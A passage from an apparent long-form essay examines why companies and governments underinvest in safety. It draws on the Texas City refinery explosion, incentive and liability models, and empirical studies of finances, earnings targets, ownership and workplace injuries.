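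The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost cutting, a failure to invest and production pressure from BP's executives had impaired process safety at Texas City. That is a strong finding about the refinery's condition, but it doesn't show that a smaller target for cuts in 1999 would have prevented the explosion. Some precautions, such as moving the trailers, would have cost very little.

The Baker panel examined BP's safety culture and did not try to establish the cause of the explosion. It found that BP hadn't always provided enough resources for process safety, but it lacked the information to say whether the company had ever deliberately withheld money to save costs. Rahmandad and colleagues cite the panel's report for the claim that the explosion "was blamed on BP's short term orientation". The panel did criticise BP's short-term focus, but its findings were more cautious than that phrase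 suggests.

### Drift in hindsight

Reason worried that people recognise latent failures only in hindsight, and the same worry applies to drift. Rasmussen made a similar point about rules. People at work never follow every instruction exactly, and civil servants can even strike by following them all. After an accident, an investigator will therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, and will just as easily find someone who cut a budget.

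The survey of executives gives a rough idea of how weak such evidence can be. Suppose 78% of hazardous plants have made short-term cuts at some point. Even if every plant that exploded had made them, such cuts would be only about 1.3 times as common at those plants as at hazardous plants in general. The size and type of the cuts would be more informative, but an investigator who starts from the explosion may pay most attention to the cuts that seem to explain it.

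In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2022) found that the main principles of resilience engineering, and of several newer approaches to workplace safety based on it, were "a collection of untested propositions". He was criticising a later school of thought, not Rasmussen's 1997 paper, but the criticism also applies to much of the evidence for drift, because accident reports cover only organisations that had accidents and the simulations assume that the theory is right.

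Drift is also hard to measure as it happens. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) explains that in software, many of the most useful signals, such as effort and remaining margin, are shares of a total, so standard methods for detecting anomalies can confuse a harmless trade-off with growing risk. For example, a team that spends 200 of its 1,000 weekly hours on testing might hire more people to write manuals. If its total rises to 2,000 hours, the share spent on testing falls from 20% to 10%, though testing hasn't been cut. Software also changes so often that a monitoring system may be out of date before the rare failure it was meant to predict occurs.

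Texas City partly answers this objection, because some of the evidence existed before the explosion. Operators had filled the tower above the range of its level gauge during most start-ups in the previous five years, and the refinery had records of this, so anyone who checked could have seen that practice differed from the written procedure. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 also included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within the next 12 to 18 months. Three people had died there the year before, which makes the prediction less impressive, but the warning shows that people inside the refinery didn't need hindsight to think it was dangerous.

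To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to choose their measures before any accident happened. They could record overdue inspections, broken alarms and hours of training at a few hundred refineries, then see whether the refineries where these got worse later had more fires and leaks. DuPont's comparison of its own plants came closest, but it measured costs and pump failures rather than explosions, which are much rarer than pump failures.

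## Who profits from a cut and who pays for the accident

Better records of overdue inspections and broken alarms would help people see a growing risk, but some of them might still gain by accepting it. Suppose everyone at the plant knew that cutting the standby crew would raise the yearly chance of a $300 million accident from 0.5% to 1%. The person deciding might collect part of the $1 million yearly saving and pay very little if the accident happened.

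### Terms of office

If cutting the crew leaves a 1% chance of an accident each year, a manager who makes the cut and leaves after three years has about a 97% chance of seeing no accident. Keeping the crew would raise that chance only to 98.5%.

Suppose the company gives her a bonus of 1% of what she saves, or $10,000 a year. Over three years the cut earns her $30,000 and adds about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of an accident during her term. She comes out ahead on average unless an accident would hurt her as much as losing about $2 million. If she also had to pay 1% of any accident loss, or $3 million, she would do better to keep the crew.

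The problem here is that she gets a larger share of the saving than of the loss, and her short stay makes little difference. If she stayed for 30 years, she would collect ten times as much in bonuses but would also be much more likely to be there for an accident, and the break-even point would rise only to about $2.5 million. A short stay matters far more when the risk takes years to rise. If she cut training instead, and the yearly risk stayed at 0.5% for five years before doubling, she would keep the whole bonus and her successors would bear all the added risk.

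Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the US Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that BP's Texas City refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003 (*Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*, 2007). She said the turnover encouraged short-term decisions, because managers could collect the reward for meeting cost targets and leave before the consequences arrived. It also persuaded employees that any new initiative would be short-lived. At BP's operations in Alaska, where corroded pipelines leaked in 2006, consultants found that senior managers stayed about three years on average.

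This fits the argument, but it doesn't show that any manager made a cut because they expected to leave. A refinery in bad condition may also wear out its managers, so the trouble could have caused some of the turnover. And people who are about to leave sometimes think about how others will remember them. Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu, in *CEO career horizon and innovation*, describe a U-shaped relationship between a chief executive's remaining time and a company's innovation, which they link to short-term profits and long-term legacy. Concern for legacy may do less to protect safety margins, though, because a new product makes a better legacy than a standby crew.

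### A worker with two tasks

A company might try to solve the problem by paying people for safety as well as output, but it would have to measure safety first. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what an employer should do when it can measure only some of a worker's tasks.

Suppose an operator at the paper mill divides her effort between output, which the mill can count, and care of the boiler, which it can't. Her pay is

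pay = fixed wage + *b* × measured output,

where *b* is the bonus rate. An hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other, so only her total hours matter to her. She also enjoys her work up to a point, and will put in 40 hours a week without any bonus.

If *b* is zero, the operator doesn't mind how she divides the 40 hours and will follow instructions, perhaps spending 30 on output and 10 on the boiler. If *b* is even slightly above zero, an hour on output earns her more than an hour on the boiler, so she moves all 10 boiler hours to output. She may also work longer, but she will spend the extra hours on output too. If the job is worthless to the mill when nobody looks after the boiler, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the mill can measure output well and the operator doesn't mind an uncertain income.

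Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to explain why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder in a hurry could skimp on the details the homeowner finds hardest to judge.

Real operators don't usually abandon the boiler for a small bonus. In a more general version of the model, each extra hour on output takes only *k* hours away from the unmeasured task. If an extra hour on output is worth *M* to the mill and an extra hour of care is worth *U*, the best bonus for an hour of output is

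*b* = *M* − *k* × *U*.

The mill should subtract the value of the care it loses from the value of the output. Suppose *M* is $60, *U* is $100 and *k* is 0.5. The best bonus is then $10 an hour, though the output is worth $60. If *k* is 0.7, the formula gives −$10, so the mill would ideally penalise output. But the operator could avoid a penalty by working slowly, so in practice the mill should pay no bonus. When the measure of output is unreliable and the operator dislikes an uncertain income, any positive bonus should be smaller than the formula gives.

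BP, by contrast, tied its refining managers' performance contracts heavily to financial results, according to Merritt. Safety counted for only 10% in their pay plans and was measured only by the rate of recordable injuries. Managers raised the site's bonuses despite the three deaths in 2004. Giving the injury rate more weight might not have helped, because a bonus for fewer injuries also rewards a measured task and could draw attention from faulty gauges to handrails.

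Employers can also divide the tasks between people. In the model, they should put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and the rest in another with weak rewards. The mill could leave the boiler to an inspector on a fixed wage, who would earn no more if output rose. But somebody still has to decide how many inspectors to employ, and if that person's bonus depends on costs, they have a reason to employ too few.

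The evidence in the article comes from sales forces and fast-food chains, not hazardous plants. An operator who stands next to a boiler also has good reason to look after it without a bonus, because it could kill her. The model probably fits managers in a distant head office better.

### When a company cannot pay for all the harm

Even a company that controlled its managers perfectly might cut the standby crew, because its owners may not have to pay the full cost of an accident. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything they have.

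Let *x* be the yearly cost of protection and *p*(*x*) the yearly chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. If an accident does harm *L*, the best level of protection for everyone together is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*.

A company with assets *A*, smaller than *L*, can lose only *A*. If it simply wants the lowest average cost, it minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*.

Suppose the company that owns the plant would be liable for the full $300 million but has only $120 million in assets. The crew costs $1 million a year and saves the company an average of only $600,000, which is 0.5% of $120 million. Cutting the crew therefore makes the owners $400,000 a year better off on average. The victims, whom the company can't fully compensate, lose an average of $900,000 a year more. The company would need at least $200 million in assets to have a reason to keep the crew.

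That calculation assumes *strict liability*, which makes the company pay for any accident it causes. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would treat going without the crew as negligence, keeping the crew frees the company from all liability, which changes its decision.

| Average cost per year | Keep the crew | Cut the crew |
|---|---|---|
| To the company, under strict liability | $1.6 million | $1.2 million |
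| To the company, under negligence | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| To everyone together | $2.5 million | $3 million |

Under a negligence rule, the company keeps the crew as long as it has more than $100 million to lose. A very poor company would still cut the crew. The rule also depends on the court knowing how much protection is enough, and the mill's engineer and finance director couldn't agree on that even for one pump.

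Shavell treated care as effort rather than money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, examined how the comparison of the two rules depends on that assumption, since money a company spends on protection can no longer compensate victims. The difference is tiny in this example because $1 million is small beside $120 million.

Governments could require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, an option discussed in Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), but this can shut out careful firms. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars but whose average losses are only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who were able and willing to pay the $100,000. Courts could instead hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which would stop a rich company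 from avoiding liability by operating through a poor one.

A rich company may also pay much less than the cost of the harm it does. BP was one of the largest companies in the world, so limited assets are a poor explanation for Texas City. Merritt reported that the federal workplace safety regulator had collected $77,860 in fines from the refinery over the twenty years before the explosion, a period in which ten workers died there. After the explosion, the regulator imposed a $21 million fine, its largest up to that time.

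### Competition

A company that wants to keep its crew may also have to compete with one that doesn't. Suppose two plants make the same chemical, and the crew at each adds $10 to the cost of a tonne. One plant cuts its crew, which saves the $10 but adds an average of $6 a tonne to its owners' accident losses. It can then lower its price by $3 and still be $1 a tonne better off. If the other plant was making a profit of $2 a tonne, it must now match the lower price and lose $1 a tonne, keep its price and lose customers, or cut its own crew.

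Both owners might prefer a law requiring everyone to keep the crew, since neither would then lose business by keeping it. Without such a law, the careful owner could wait for the rival to have an accident, but at a risk of 1% a year, the average wait is 100 years.

Competition alone isn't enough to make the cut profitable. If both companies could pay the full $300 million, cutting the crew would save $10 a tonne but add an average of $15 in accident losses, so the careful plant would have lower costs in the long run. But its owners and lenders would have to be very patient, because the careless plant would report higher profits in most decades. We would need company records to find out whether safer firms really do survive less often.

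### Reputation, prosecution and patient owners

Reputation gives a company more to lose. Suppose customers would desert the $120 million company after an accident, costing it another $100 million in future profits. It would then have $220 million at stake, enough to make the crew worth keeping even under strict liability. This incentive works best for a company like an airline, whose passengers know its name and can switch to a competitor. A company that sells a bulk chemical to other factories may have less to fear, because the people who live near its plant aren't its customers.

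A prison sentence can deter people who don't have enough money to pay for the harm they cause, which is why Shavell included criminal liability among the remedies, though he noted that it is costly to impose. It would also be a threat to the manager with the three-year term, whose savings are tiny beside a $300 million accident. But prosecutors would have to show that she did something criminal, which would be very difficult if the plant met every regulation and she cut the crew years before the accident. Fear of blame can also lead to too much protection, as it may have with the year-2000 repairs.

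Some evidence suggests that making executives personally liable in civil law makes workplaces safer. In 2009 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that executives who don't sit on a company's board owe shareholders the same duties as directors, so shareholders could sue them for neglecting those duties. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) compared workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces owned by companies incorporated elsewhere, from 2006 to 2011. Injury rates in the two groups followed similar trends before the ruling, but in the two years after it they fell by about 8% to 11% at the Delaware companies relative to the others. The fall was larger at companies where no executive responsible for risk sat on the board, where the ruling should have mattered most, and smaller at companies that were already short of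 money.

The comparison is good, but it concerns ordinary injuries, which an executive can reduce and measure within a couple of years. These lawsuits also recover the company's losses rather than the victims'. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued directors and officers over the company's fines and lost income. An executive who fears only that kind of lawsuit has less reason to worry about harm to outsiders that the company won't have to pay for.

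Owners who plan to keep a plant for decades have more reason than a short-term manager to care about risks that build up slowly. *Corporate social responsibility and insider horizon* (2024) found that insiders with a long-term outlook promote social responsibility, especially when they have long-term pay contracts or when long-term investors hold more of the shares. But social responsibility covers much more than accident prevention, and a patient owner with $120 million still can't lose more than that. Delaying a manager's pay has a similar limit. If the company held back her $30,000 bonus for ten years and could cancel it after an accident, she would have only $30,000 at risk, far less than the $2 million needed to change her decision.

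An owner who plans to sell can profit from protection if the next owner can see its results. Shen and colleagues cite research that found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after private equity firms bought listed companies, even though such firms usually aim to sell within a few years. The firms benefited because companies with fewer injuries were more likely to return to the stock market. An injury rate is easy to show to a buyer, but a lower chance of an explosion is much harder to prove.

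### Voters and disaster relief

Politicians have their own reasons to neglect protection. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied more than 3,000 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they had records of natural disaster damage and of federal spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They estimated how each kind of spending changed the vote for the president's party, controlling for the damage, the party's previous result, lasting differences between counties and national swings.

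Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote on average, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also compared each county's damage with its earlier preparedness spending. They estimated that 1% more preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage in the next election cycle, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Counting later years, and allowing for interest and for flood defences wearing out, they put the total at about $15 per dollar. Given the standard error, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The $15 figure is also an average for past projects, and the next dollar would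 probably save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. The US Chamber of Commerce gives a similar figure of $13, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

The reason preparedness won no votes is less clear. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, and shared benefits such as clearing debris won none. Almost all preparedness spending pays for shared benefits, so voters may have ignored it because it gave no money directly to individuals, rather than because the disaster hadn't happened yet.

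Morvan and Paty later found the same pattern in France. Their paper, *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2023), covers municipalities where mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Disasters reduced the mayors' chances of winning. Prevention plans reduced the cost of disasters to local budgets, but voters didn't reward mayors for them.

The main challenge comes from surveys. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked 2,932 Americans in 2021 whether prevention or relief should have priority, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. They also described imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. Since people may give worthier answers in a survey than in a polling booth, Gilens and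 colleagues also looked at 11 real referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. The difference means little with so few cases, but voters clearly don't reject prevention when asked about it directly.

The survey findings and the election results can both be true. Everyone in the survey read what the governor had spent, whereas a real voter may never hear about a levee that held. If so, a president can still win more votes with relief, even if he or she knows that preparedness saves $15 for every dollar spent and voters would approve of it. Politicians may also misjudge what the public wants. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

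In the late 1990s the US Federal Emergency Management Agency made prevention easier to notice through Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9% higher in counties with the programme than elsewhere. The agency didn't choose the communities at random, so something else may explain the difference. A new administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where some people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

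## What company records show about money and safety

If companies cut back on protection when money is short, their safety should get worse after bad years and better after good ones. Economists have looked for this pattern in the records of thousands of American companies. The most useful studies compare each company with itself at different times, because a well-run company may be both safer and more profitable than a badly run one without either causing the other.

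### Companies short of money

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose counted an event as an accident if it caused death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. She compared each year's accidents with the airline's operating margin in the previous year, which is the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin meant that the cost of an accident could not lower the margin used to explain it. She also allowed for the length of flights, flying in Alaska or abroad, and changes over time in technology and regulation.

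When an airline's profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in Rose's data, its accident rate was about 7.4% lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The true figure could plausibly range from about 15% fewer accidents to very slightly more. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, so it probably doesn't arise because some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety.

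In that comparison, the same rise in margin went with about 19% fewer accidents at small airlines, 13% fewer at medium-sized ones and 5% fewer at the six largest, where the effect could easily have been zero. Rose suggested that the link may be weaker at the largest airlines because regulators watch them more closely, or because they can borrow more easily in a bad year. The main problem with her comparison is that something else could cause both low profits and accidents. For example, an airline that expands too fast might lose money and hire inexperienced pilots at the same time.

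*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) covers injuries at workplaces owned by 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. Companies don't generally track their safety spending, so Cohn and Wardlaw had to infer cuts from injuries. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries at the same workplace were about 5.6% higher the following year, after allowing for trends in its industry and state. That is a little less than one extra injury at the average workplace, which had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year.

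Cohn and Wardlaw warned that this result is not strong evidence that debt causes injuries. They therefore looked for occasions when companies gained or lost money for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the American government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 lenders stopped lending just as some companies had large debts to renew.
- When oil prices rose during the 2000s, oil producers had more money to spend at their workplaces outside the oil business.

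In each case they compared the affected workplaces with similar ones elsewhere. Their estimates imply that a typical increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by about 8% to 12%. The oil test included only 150 affected workplaces from 19 companies. Something else might explain any one of the three results, but it is harder to think of something that would explain them all.

Lenders can also add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety deteriorated after companies broke the terms of their loans. Such a breach gives creditors the power to demand cost cuts. The paper contrasts this finding with earlier research on the benefits of creditors' supervision.

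### When a day of production is worth more

More money does not always make a company safer. For example, a paper mill's inspector might want to shut the boiler for six days when the sales manager will allow only four. If the price of paper doubles, the mill can easily afford the inspection, but each day of it costs twice as much in lost sales.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated the effect of pressure to produce from the effect of having more money in American metal mines. It used short-term swings in world commodity prices, which a mine's own safety is unlikely to influence. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially. When a mine's cash flow increased without its output becoming more valuable, injuries fell. In a boom, the pressure to keep producing generally outweighed the benefit of having more money.

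This fits Cohn and Wardlaw's oil test, in which the extra money reached workplaces that did not produce oil. It also means a rise in a company's profits is a poor guide to what will happen to safety, unless we know why profits rose.

### Targets and shareholders

A profitable listed company can still be under strong pressure to earn a little more, because investors can punish it severely for missing analysts' earnings forecasts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent.

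In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used workplace records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to compare companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were higher in the first group. Ozel put the difference at 10% to 15% in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (2017). Companies in the first group also had heavier workloads and made unusually large cuts to discretionary spending.

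The comparison is observational, and companies that only just meet a forecast may differ from others in many ways. But the pattern is hard to explain by financial trouble, which should have led to the most injuries at companies that missed the forecast, or by heavy workloads, which should have led to the most at companies that beat it comfortably.

Airlines show a similar pattern. Peter Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, his university, airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Rose had assumed that risk changes steadily with profit, so her method could not have detected a higher risk near a profit target. Managers close to a target may have the most to gain from a small cut to maintenance, while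 those who will miss it by a wide margin may have little reason to make one.

If shareholders' expectations are part of the problem, safety should depend on who owns the company. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that American coal mines became less safe after listed companies took them over, mostly at the mines where productivity rose most. The decline in safety was concentrated at mines whose previous private owners had strong local ties, so some of it may reflect the loss of an owner who knew the miners rather than pressure from the stock market.

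Private equity firms take listed companies private, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Injuries fall after these buyouts, which is surprising given the findings on debt. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) identified workplaces belonging to 244 listed companies bought between 1997 and 2007, and used those with injury records from both before and after the purchase. They compared each with up to five workplaces of similar size in the same industry.

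Injuries fell by 11.1% to 15.0% relative to the comparison group from the four years before a purchase to the four years after. That is about three to five fewer injuries a year at an average workplace of 448 people. OSHA's surprise inspections also found fewer violations, and serious violations became 22% to 29% less likely, which suggests that companies were preventing injuries rather than just reporting fewer of them.

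Injuries fell less where the buyers had used more debt, which agrees with the earlier result. They fell more at companies that many analysts had followed or whose shareholders had traded often. One former private equity executive told the researchers that buyers sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, and said "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Relief from short-term earnings pressure might explain the fall in injuries, but Cohn and colleagues called this explanation speculative. Private equity firms don't choose companies at random, and may have picked ones whose problems were easy to fix. Injuries didn't fall after purchases of companies that were already private, though that sample was small.

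### Does safety cost the company?

In the earlier example of two competing chemical plants, the careful one could lose its customers before the careless one had an accident. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, by Mark Pagell and colleagues (2020), is the largest test of whether something like this happens. The researchers studied more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and concluded that those providing a safe workplace had significantly lower odds of survival.

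According to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, organisations with claims for disabling injuries survived up to 56% longer than those without. Most of the researchers had expected the opposite. The advantage was greatest for large, old organisations. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claim costs were more likely to harm young or fast-growing firms.

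The finding could also arise because busy firms have more claims and survive longer, even if they save nothing on safety. Charles and colleagues found that mines have more injuries when prices are high, which is also when a mine is least likely to close. Pagell and colleagues controlled for growth and output per worker, but sometimes had only rough stand-ins for what they wanted to measure. Small firms can also go a year without claims by luck, but that kind of noise would normally hide a relationship rather than create one.

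By contrast, Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with unusually high injury rates were worth about 6% less to investors, though poor management could cause both the injuries and the low value. A better test would be to make randomly chosen firms safer and see what happened to them.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had not been chosen. Injuries fell by 9.5% after inspections, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers detected no effect on sales, jobs, credit ratings or company survival. The U.S. Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as only moderate, because the researchers didn't know exactly which workplaces had been in the draw and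 had to build the comparison group themselves.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme in which they did know. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen for inspection led to 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Again, the researchers found no significant effect on business. The reduction in injuries was much smaller than in California, although the two studies counted different injuries.

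Each federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury. This seemingly low figure leaves out whatever the workplaces spent on repairs. These trials don't refute Pagell and colleagues, because preventing 3% of injuries may cost too little to affect a company's survival.

The most recent study suggests the answer depends on the hazard. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants it inspected but did not fine.

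| Size of fine | Change in employment | Change in the chance of closing |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 per worker | about 5% higher | about 50% lower |
| Over $100 per worker | about 1% lower | about 70% higher |

Watson's explanation is that small fines usually concern hazards that are cheap to fix. Employers can often protect workers from lead by having contaminated clothes washed, and the average fine for lead violations is $12 per worker. Methylene chloride, a chemical used in construction, can require expensive air filters and monitoring, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. Some managers may not realise that fixing a hazard cheaply would save them money until an inspector makes them fix it.

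Watson also worked out when a well-informed company would fix a hazard without waiting for an inspector. Let *C* be the cost of the fix per worker, *B* what it saves the company, *F* the fine and *π* the chance of an inspection. If an inspector comes, the company has to make the repair anyway and pay the fine. It therefore does better to act first if

*C* − *B* ≤ *F* × *π* ÷ (1 − *π*).

If the chance of an inspection is 2%, a fine of $6,500 per worker gives a company a financial reason to spend only about $133 per worker more on safety than it gets back. Fixing a hazard that costs the company little but harms its workers a great deal could easily exceed that limit.

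The size of a fine isn't random, so plants with large fines may already have been in worse shape than the plants they were matched with. But other evidence also suggests that some protection reduces output. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) examined American coal mines after regulators cited them for "flagrant" violations, with penalties of up to $220,000. Injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6%, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. Those savings would leave out most of the value of a lower chance of an explosion, since most mines wouldn't have had one anyway.

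### From injuries to catastrophes

That omission affects nearly all of this research. In the figures Cohn and Wardlaw cite, the most common workplace injuries are sprains, bruises, cuts and fractures, and the leading causes are falls, overexertion and contact with objects. Measures that prevent these injuries do little to prevent an explosion, which is why the low injury rate at Texas City was misleading.

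Researchers often study injuries because they are common enough to compare statistically. To have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference in risk between two groups, researchers need roughly 1,700 events in each. If each workplace has 15 injuries a year, a one-year study would need about 113 workplaces in each group. If each plant has a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, a one-year study of catastrophes would need about 170,000 plants in each group. The airlines in Rose's study had about 980 accidents in 30 years, of which only about 120 were fatal, and her estimates for fatal accidents alone were much less precise.

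Companies may treat the risk of catastrophe differently from the risk of injury. Injuries are frequent and visible, and they cost an employer money within months. If companies under pressure neglect even injury prevention, they should be more tempted to neglect protection whose benefits nobody can see. But a company might also guard most carefully against the accident that could destroy it, and regulators watch nuclear reactors far more closely than warehouse floors. We need evidence from an industry where catastrophe is the main concern.

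From the late 1990s, many American states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Regulated utilities had earned returns that depended little on how efficiently their reactors ran. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety to cut costs.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used several measures of safety to compare changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others. She found that after the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity. In her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, she wrote a little more cautiously that safety didn't worsen and may have improved.

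Her explanation is that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents. If a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, each day of shutdown costs its owner $960,000 in sales. A faulty pump that might stop the reactor therefore threatens production as well as safety, so people on both sides of the budget contest want it repaired.

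However, the sales changed the reactors' owners as well as their market. Few utilities had owned more than one or two reactors, so some of the improvement may have come from the new owners' greater experience. Reliability is also not the same as safety, and the result may not apply elsewhere. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that the effect of deregulation on reactors' reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

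No American reactor melted down during these years, so Hausman had to rely on less serious events, much as the FAA relied on engine shutdowns. Her evidence is most convincing for safety measures that also keep a reactor running. An owner has less commercial reason to maintain an emergency pump that the reactor will probably never need.

Protection does not always lose to production. Injuries fell after private equity purchases, reactors became at least as safe under owners who wanted profits, and Rose found no rise in airline accidents after the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978. The data support the narrower claim that protection tends to lose when a company is short of cash, when stopping production becomes more expensive, or when a small cut would let managers reach a target. Safety spending does better when it also prevents interruptions or quickly pays for itself. A standby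 crew does neither in an ordinary year, so it seems likely to be cut, but none of these studies measured what happens to such reserves.

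## When protection keeps or gains money

If protection loses budget contests because its benefits are uncertain, slow and hard to see, it should do better when something makes them certain, quick or visible. An accident can do this, but only after the harm. Counts of near misses, insurance premiums and maintenance that raises output can do it before anyone is hurt. But visibility can also attract money to safety work that protects nobody and should not be funded.

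### After an accident

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that companies swing between safety and other goals. After a serious error, a company focuses more on safety and less on goals such as innovation. Both effects weaken with time, and new errors follow. They developed this theory from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on 146 drug companies.

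UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the drug companies studied, or 33%, had a serious error between 1997 and 2004. Serious errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to win approval for a new one, and having to add a boxed warning to a label. Afterwards, companies tested their drugs more, published more articles about new clinical trials and applied for significantly fewer patents.

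Clinical trials are a rough measure of protection, because a drug company also needs them to sell its drugs and may run another trial just to get approval for one the regulator has rejected. Polidoro explains in *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016), an article on Fernando Fischmann's website, that the extra attention also reached the companies' other drugs, which is a better sign of a general shift. He describes the swing as a change in the burden of proof. Soon after an error, a company won't launch a product until somebody proves it safe, but later it will launch unless somebody proves the product unsafe.

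Failure can improve performance as well as shift attention. strategy+business describes a study of more than 4,600 rocket launches between 1957 and 2004, with 426 failures. Organisations that had already had a failure were less likely to fail later than those with a clean record. However, an organisation that launches more rockets has more chances to fail and also gets more practice, so it is hard to separate the effect of failure from the effect of practice.

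The money may also go to preventing a repeat of the last accident rather than a different kind. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than a quarter of a million barrels of oil off Alaska in 1989. Congress then passed the Oil Pollution Act, and Exxon introduced a new system for managing hazards. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout of BP's Macondo well, found that government and industry had made tankers safer but had made too little effort to apply the same lessons to deepwater drilling.

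The fading isn't necessarily a mistake, because a frightened company may overspend at first. The manager in the earlier example saw an even chance that cutting the standby crew had doubled the risk. After one accident, the manager should raise the estimate of the extra losses from $750,000 to $1 million a year. The crew costs the same amount, so rehiring it would be expected only to break even.

If the manager rehires the crew and then cuts it again after ten years without an accident, the case for the cut is no stronger than it was the day after the original accident, because the crew was on duty the whole time.

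Liu and Triantis simulated the swing in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. They used no new data, but their assumptions implied that companies that put more emphasis on safety would have fewer errors and therefore learn less from failure. These companies need something other than accidents to remind them of the danger.

### Counting what nearly happened

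In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. Their company warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the airline whose plane later crashed.

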